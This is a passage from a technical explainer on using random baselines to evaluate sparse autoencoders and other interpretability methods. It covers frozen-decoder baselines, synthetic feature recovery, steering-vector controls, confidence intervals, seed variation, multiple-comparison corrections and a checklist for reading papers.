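The idea for this baseline came from watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, the SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end of training, and most of its decoder directions had barely moved. After 10% of the steps, it explained 82%, and the similarities between its decoder directions and their starting directions clustered near 0.8. The researchers proposed that SAEs are "lazy", meaning that they get most of their performance from small adjustments to a random start.

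Those snapshots cover only the first tenth of training, and other work suggests that directions keep changing long after reconstruction levels off. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* measured how well decoder directions agreed between SAEs trained from different random starts. In a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction stopped improving within 20 epochs (passes through the data), but agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, ending at 2.44 times the level expected of random dictionaries. For one layer of Pythia-410M, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level with enough training.

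*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* provides evidence on the other side. It found that, with limited compute, an SAE's reconstruction can appear to have converged while its directions agree between runs hardly more than random ones would. "Lazy" may therefore describe a briefly trained SAE well. Whether it also fits the fully trained SAEs in the main comparison depends on how far their directions had moved by the end of training.

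### The floor of the causal editing score

An SAE can get a causal editing score of 0.5 without being able to change one fact while preserving the others. An edit that changes nothing gets 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for preserving the others, which average to 0.5. An edit that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect gets 1 and 0, which also average to 0.5. An SAE can score below 0.5 if its decoder damages the activations, as the shuffled decoder did.

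In layer 12, the trained SAE scored 0.72, the Frozen Encoder 0.64 and the covariance-matched Frozen Decoder 0.55. Measured from 0.5, the gains were 0.22, 0.14 and 0.05. The fully random decoder therefore lost most of the trained SAE's advantage, which is less obvious from the raw scores.

In the other two layers, causal editing scores barely differed between the SAEs. The trained ones scored 0.51 in layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.53 in layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, and the baselines scored between 0.48 and 0.52. One baseline for Llama failed completely during training, explaining none of the variance and reaching a sparse probing accuracy of exactly 0.500, but it still scored 0.485 on causal editing. The fully trained SAE of the same kind scored only 0.527, so close scores in these layers are weak evidence about whether the SAEs found real features.

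### Recovering features that are known in advance

The true features of Gemma are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from features they chose themselves. They placed 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, combined them to make activation vectors, and checked how many directions each SAE recovered. They tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one.

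When all features occurred equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none. When some features were more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. Those three still explained about 71% of the variance, so their reconstruction quality was a poor indicator of how many true features they had found.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the true features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), but an SAE learns the diagonal directions (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). It can reconstruct the first feature by activating the first two latents at 0.71, since their vertical parts cancel. Activating the first and third latents at 0.71 reconstructs the second feature. Both reconstructions are perfect, yet no latent matches a true feature, and the first latent is active for both. The sparsity requirement is supposed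 to discourage this solution because it uses two latents per feature when one would be enough, but training may not find the sparser solution.

Because the true features are known, this experiment is cleaner evidence than any test on a real model could be that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovering them. It is weaker evidence about how badly SAEs do on language models. The researchers argue that realistic data would only be harder, since their artificial features occur independently of one another. But the artificial data may be harder in one respect, because its features are much closer together and so easier to confuse. Both experiments have 32 directions per dimension. If the directions are random, a typical feature's nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 in the artificial space, against 0.09 for 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions.

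The large difference between TopK and BatchTopK also calls for caution. The two designs differ only in whether they limit active latents per input or per batch, so it would be surprising if one could learn the features and the other fundamentally could not. Training details probably account for much of the failure.

To check the result on more realistic data, the researchers used *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a set of large artificial datasets whose features are correlated and arranged in hierarchies. They measured recovery by finding the most similar learned direction for each true feature and averaging the cosine similarities. With 100 active latents, TopK again did best with 0.83, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored about 0.5 and Matryoshka scored 0.38. All four explained at least 84% of the variance.

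Chanin got better recovery on the same benchmark with some of the same designs. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with the benchmark's recommended settings, paired each latent with a different true feature, and found average similarities between 0.56 and 0.79. The two measures aren't interchangeable, but the results suggest that settings strongly affect how much an SAE recovers.

Sparse probing did better in Chanin's study than the frozen baselines might suggest. SAEs with more accurate decoder directions generally had higher probing accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.70 when the probe used one latent to detect one feature. A test that ignores the decoder can still track its accuracy if the encoder and decoder usually improve together during normal training, a link that the frozen baselines deliberately break. Sparse probing may therefore be useful for ranking ordinary SAEs, even though a high score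 doesn't guarantee that a particular SAE is good. But scores reached a ceiling when the probe used 16 latents, with accuracy on these single features above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, including ones with much less accurate directions than others.

On Gemma, the frozen baselines came about as close to the trained version for TopK as for the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues inferred that TopK's success with known features was an artifact of the simple artificial data. But they also argue that these tests can't show whether an SAE has found the right features. If they are right, TopK could have recovered more real features than the other designs without the tests showing it.

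### Are the trained SAEs better?

The fully trained SAE did significantly better than the frozen baselines in most comparisons, so it is too strong to say that the baselines generally match it. Korznikov and colleagues trained three copies of each version from different random seeds. They compared the fully trained SAE with five baselines, for two kinds of SAE in three layers, which makes 30 comparisons per test. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for single-latent sparse probing and in 20 for causal editing. If the trained and frozen SAEs had been equally good, only one or two of each 30 should have reached significance by chance.

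The remaining comparisons don't show that the SAEs were equal, because three copies are too few to detect a modest difference. In the main sparse probing result, the trained SAE averaged 0.721 with a standard deviation of 0.026, and the Frozen Decoder averaged 0.692 with a standard deviation of 0.014. With that much variation, only a gap of about 0.04 or more would have been significant. The data are consistent with a true advantage for the trained SAE of anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.08.

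The sparse probing test also adds noise. Chanin ran it five times on one unchanged SAE for the same layer and estimated that two single scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The headline gap of 0.03 is slightly below that threshold. A newer version of the test uses 113 datasets instead of five and can detect differences as small as 0.004. Repeating the comparison with this version would remove most of the test noise, but not the variation between training runs.

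The trained SAEs' advantage is therefore real on most tests but often small relative to the score. A published score of 0.72 is less impressive when a dictionary of random directions scores 0.69. Korznikov and colleagues now describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of SAE train all three baselines on the same data, use several seeds where possible, and report the gap on each test separately. At the scale of their main experiment, training the baselines adds about 36 hours on one graphics card per seed.

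## Choosing a baseline and calculating the difference

Frozen SAE baselines take hours to train, but many other baselines need little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that rotating a layer, resetting one block of a network or shuffling the labels takes at most one run of the model over the data. It is harder to pick a baseline that fits the claim, keep everything else equal, and work out whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

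### Matching the baseline to the claim

| Claim | What to randomize | What to keep | What a clear win still doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This axis is special" | The layer's axes, with a random rotation | The network's weights | That training made the axis special |
| "Training produced this" | The network's weights | The architecture | That this unit is better than a mixture of its neighbours |
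| "The SAE found this" | The SAE's encoder, decoder or both | The trained network and the number of latents | That the network uses what the latent represents |
| "The label is right" | Which label goes with which unit | The units and the test inputs | That the unit is a natural one to label |
| "The network uses this" | Which latent or direction the researcher edits | The size of the edit | That the label is right |

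An unsuitable baseline can be easy to beat. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment with linear probes trained to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative from BERT's activations. The probes beat guessing at every layer, which shows that the activations contain information about sentiment, but the words of the review already supply some of that information. The researchers then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the trained network did significantly better than those copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained network did significantly better.

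The baseline also depends on which weights are randomized. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The learned embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. When the researchers kept those embeddings but randomized the weights in every later block, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained blocks instead raised it slightly from 45%, so they did add something. If the researchers had randomized the embeddings too, they would have attributed to the later blocks geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

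### Keeping everything else equal

The real and random units should differ only in the thing under test. Several other differences can creep in:

| What could differ | How it could distort the comparison |
|---|---|
| Length of the vector | A longer vector makes a larger edit to the activations |
| Firing rate (the share of inputs on which a unit is active) | A unit that is active on half of all text is hard to label, whatever its direction |
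| Sparsity (how many latents are active at once) | More active latents make reconstruction easier |
| Number of units | The best of 73,728 units will usually beat the best of 1,000 by luck |
| Data | A collection full of dog photographs produces many "dog detectors" |
| Labeller and scorer | A stronger language model writes and applies better labels |
| Selection rule | Hand-picked units outscore randomly drawn ones |

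Equal length isn't always enough when researchers edit a model. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, studied steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They measured the overall disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of predictions is from another. For a small edit of size c along a direction v of length 1,

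KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to movement in each direction. Suppose vᵀFv is 4 for the real direction and 1 for a random one. At equal length, the real direction disturbs the predictions four times as much, so it may change the behaviour of interest only because it changes everything more. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted c separately for each direction until the KL divergence on unrelated prompts was about 0.1.

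How an analyst draws random directions can also determine the result. An isotropic direction can be drawn by scaling a vector of independent normal values to length 1. For a covariance-matched direction, the analyst multiplies those values by a square root of the activations' covariance matrix before scaling. In a layer with two uncorrelated axes whose variances are 9 and 1, activations have an average variance of 5 along isotropic directions and 7 along covariance-matched directions.

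Earlier work had found that replacing GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstruction changed the model's predictions far more than an isotropic random error of the same size, which made SAE errors look pathological. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) instead used the difference between two covariance-matched random vectors as the baseline, and much of the discrepancy disappeared, though the amount varied by layer. Lee and Heimersheim also moved activations along the decoder directions of individual latents. These directions always had more effect than isotropic ones, but they had more or less effect than the covariance-matched baseline depending on the kind of SAE.

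*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) obtains random directions by subtracting the activations of two randomly paired inputs, so the directions follow the data's covariance without requiring an estimate of it. Isotropic draws suit a claim about all possible directions, while covariance-matched draws suit a claim that a direction matters more than the layer's general pattern of variation would predict. An analyst who is unsure can run both and report the baseline that is harder to beat.

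A baseline can also be too similar to the vector being tested. Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to make the model Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, which they built by averaging the differences in activations between paired texts. For one baseline, they flipped the sign of each difference at random before averaging. Much of each difference lay along the same line, so the flipped average often did too, and a quarter of the 320 baseline vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. Only four had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had similarities above 0.8. A larger effect from a vector this similar is weak evidence against the real one, so Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the similarities with the result.

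### Choosing a score that can show a difference

The usual test of a label mixes passages that activate a latent with random passages that don't. Suppose a latent is active on the word "bank" only in texts about rivers, but its label is just "the word 'bank'". If one random passage in 100 contains "bank", a scorer using this label will be right about every positive example and 99% of the negatives, even though the label omits the river context. If the negatives are instead all passages about money that contain "bank", the scorer will get every one of them wrong, and its accuracy will fall to 50%.

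An analyst can also count how many latents have these harder negatives, since a latent that is active on every "bank" has none. This count may distinguish a trained network from a random one even if their average scores are similar, as token entropy did for Heap and colleagues.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses another kind of hard negative, passages on which the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar decoder direction is active. It reports scores for these and for random negatives separately. It also uses different articles for writing and testing the labels. One language model writes the labels and another tests them, then they swap roles to show whether the result depends on which model does which.

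Another check is to write new texts from the label and see whether they activate the latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that responded to the word "Hates" in film titles but had been labelled "third-person singular verbs". Texts written from that plausible label failed to activate the latent.

None of these tests shows whether the model uses the latent. To a first approximation, the average effect of a latent on the output is

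average of (a × g) = (average a) × (average g) + covariance of a and g

where a is the latent's activation and g is how strongly the output responds to the latent's direction on that input. Suppose g is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest, and the latent has an activation of 2 on the first half and 0 on the second. The average of g is 0, so the first term is 0, but the true average effect is 1. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) measured both terms in four models. The covariance made up a median of 27% to 51% of their combined size, depending on the model, and including it reversed the predicted direction of the effect in 4% to 26% of cases. Scores based only on average activation miss this term, so researchers need to switch the latent off, or change its value, and measure what happens.

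These causal tests need a baseline too, because almost any edit changes the output a little. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* compares edits to chosen latents with edits to random latents from the same SAE. The SAE came from a small network that forecasts implied volatility, the size of future price swings suggested by option prices. The standard analysis found five families of concepts, and probes could read four market quantities from the latents, but only one family affected the forecasts more than random latents did. That family represented moneyness, or how an option's agreed price compares with the current market price, and its effect was 4.49 times the baseline.

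The SAE therefore encoded several quantities that the network didn't seem to depend on, at least through single latents. The baseline of random latents is demanding, though, because a latent that matters can still fail the test if most of the others matter just as much.

### Calculating the difference

In this invented example, a language model scores labels for 100 latents from an SAE trained on a real network and 100 from an SAE trained on a random one. The averages are 0.80 and 0.78, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.12. The standard error of the difference is

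√(0.12²/100 + 0.12²/100) = 0.017

The 95% interval for the difference extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, which gives 0.02 ± 0.033, or −0.013 to 0.053. If guessing scores 0.5, the random group scores 0.28 above guessing, which is 93% of the real group's margin of 0.30.

The interval includes zero, but this doesn't show that the two groups are equal. It also includes 0.05, which might be an important difference. If the true difference were 0.02, an experiment of this size would find a significant result only about 22% of the time. The number of latents per group needed to raise that to 80% is

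n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.12² / 0.02² ≈ 565

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many latents.

Researchers who want to show that two groups are practically equal should decide in advance on the largest difference they would consider unimportant. If they choose 0.03, the whole interval has to lie between −0.03 and 0.03. The interval in the example reaches 0.053, so the data can't establish that the groups differ or that they are practically equal.

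### Seeds as independent repeats

This calculation treats each latent as a separate piece of evidence, which is reasonable for a claim about two particular SAEs. But most papers make claims about a method, such as a new SAE design. The latents in one SAE share a random initialization and training run, so they can all be a little better or worse together. For a claim about a method, each independent observation is therefore a whole SAE trained from a different seed.

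Suppose the true average score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02. The variance of a group's measured average is

0.02²/(seeds) + 0.12²/(seeds × latents per seed)

| Seeds per group | Latents scored per seed | Total latents per group | 95% interval on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | ±0.065 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | ±0.056 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | ±0.020 |

Scoring a hundred times as many latents from one SAE barely narrows the interval, while training ten SAEs narrows it to less than a third. The intervals in the table also depend on knowing how much seeds vary, which nobody can estimate from one seed. Korznikov and colleagues scored interpretability on only one seed, so their comparison of 0.87 with 0.90 includes no estimate of the variation between training runs.

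Each repeat of the random-network baseline uses a new set of weights, and each repeat of the rotated-layer baseline uses a new rotation. Repeating the rotation ten times on one trained network measures how much the result varies between rotations, but not how much it would differ for another trained network.

Some claims concern a single fixed object, such as one steering vector. The analyst can then draw B random versions, count the number k that score at least as high as the real one, and calculate

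p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

For the sign-flipped vectors in *SteerCheck*, this gives 5/321, or about 0.016. The formula is valid for any number of draws, but p can never be smaller than 1/(B + 1). Luo and colleagues first used 100 draws for each of three baselines. After they corrected for the three baselines, the smallest possible p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so no vector could have met their threshold of 0.01. They then raised the number of draws to 320.

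### Searching thousands of units

A large SAE gives chance many opportunities. Suppose a useless latent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing some test. In an SAE with 73,728 latents, all of them useless, about 74 would pass:

73,728 × 0.001 = 73.7

An SAE that found nothing could therefore still produce a figure with ten striking latents. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here, it lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0000007, and getting a p-value that small from the formula above would take nearly 1.5 million random draws.

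Comparing counts is usually more practical. If 500 latents pass in a trained SAE and 74 pass in a random SAE of the same size, about 15% of the 500 are probably flukes. Alternatively, the analyst can pick the ten most promising latents using half the data and test just those on the other half, which lowers the threshold only to 0.005.

The same problem arises with combinations of concepts. In the implied-volatility study, the interaction between moneyness and one other family beat a baseline of 300 random pairs, with a p-value of 0.030. Five families make ten possible pairs. If the researchers tested all ten, this result wouldn't be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

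### Existing protocols

Researchers have built random baselines into a few standard procedures. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, did so for TCAV, a method that tests whether a concept such as "striped" affects an image classifier's decisions:

1. Collect images of the concept and a set of random images.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell their activations apart, and take the direction perpendicular to its boundary.
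3. Calculate the share of zebra images for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra".

Even a random set of images will produce a direction in step 2. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images each time. They kept a concept only if its average score differed significantly from 0.5. In one layer, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

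The 500 runs aren't fully independent, because they all use the same concept images. If they were independent and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 would be more than four standard errors from 0.5. But using the same set of random images as the "concept" in every run could plausibly produce a deviation of 0.02.

Later versions compare concepts with random concepts directly. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) trains 30 directions per concept and compares their scores with the scores of directions that separate one random set of images from another. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) found that the original test underestimated how much random directions vary. Its own test shuffles which images count as examples of the concept and recalculates the direction each time. This produced no false positives among the concepts tested.

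Korznikov and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a new SAE design also run every test they use to support it on the three frozen baselines. This protocol doesn't specify how many latents to score or the smallest difference that matters, so researchers still have to do the calculations above. It also uses the trained network throughout, so it can't show whether a result depends on what that network learned.

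*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report whether other explanations fit the same evidence. Beating a random baseline doesn't show whether any do. The paper's example is a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is on. Keeping only A or only B reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, so both explanations would easily beat a random one. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that the explanation with only B is incomplete. Forcing B to 1 does the same for the explanation with only A.

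### Checklist for reading a paper

1. Is the claim about an axis, the effect of training, an SAE, a label or the model's behaviour, and did the researchers randomize the corresponding part?
2. What could the random version still learn? A frozen decoder with a trained encoder can get good labels without good directions.
3. Do the real and random units match in number, firing rate and size of edit?
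4. Did the researchers choose the units at random, or at least by the same rule in both groups?
5. Do the negative examples share words or textures with the positive ones?
6. How many separately trained or randomized copies does each average include? With only one, a gap of a few hundredths means little.
7. Does the paper give an interval for the difference? If it calls two results equal, is the interval narrow enough to rule out a difference that matters?
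8. How many units, layers and tests did the researchers search before they found the examples they show?
9. If the paper claims that the model uses a unit, does editing that unit change the output more than an equally large edit to a random one?
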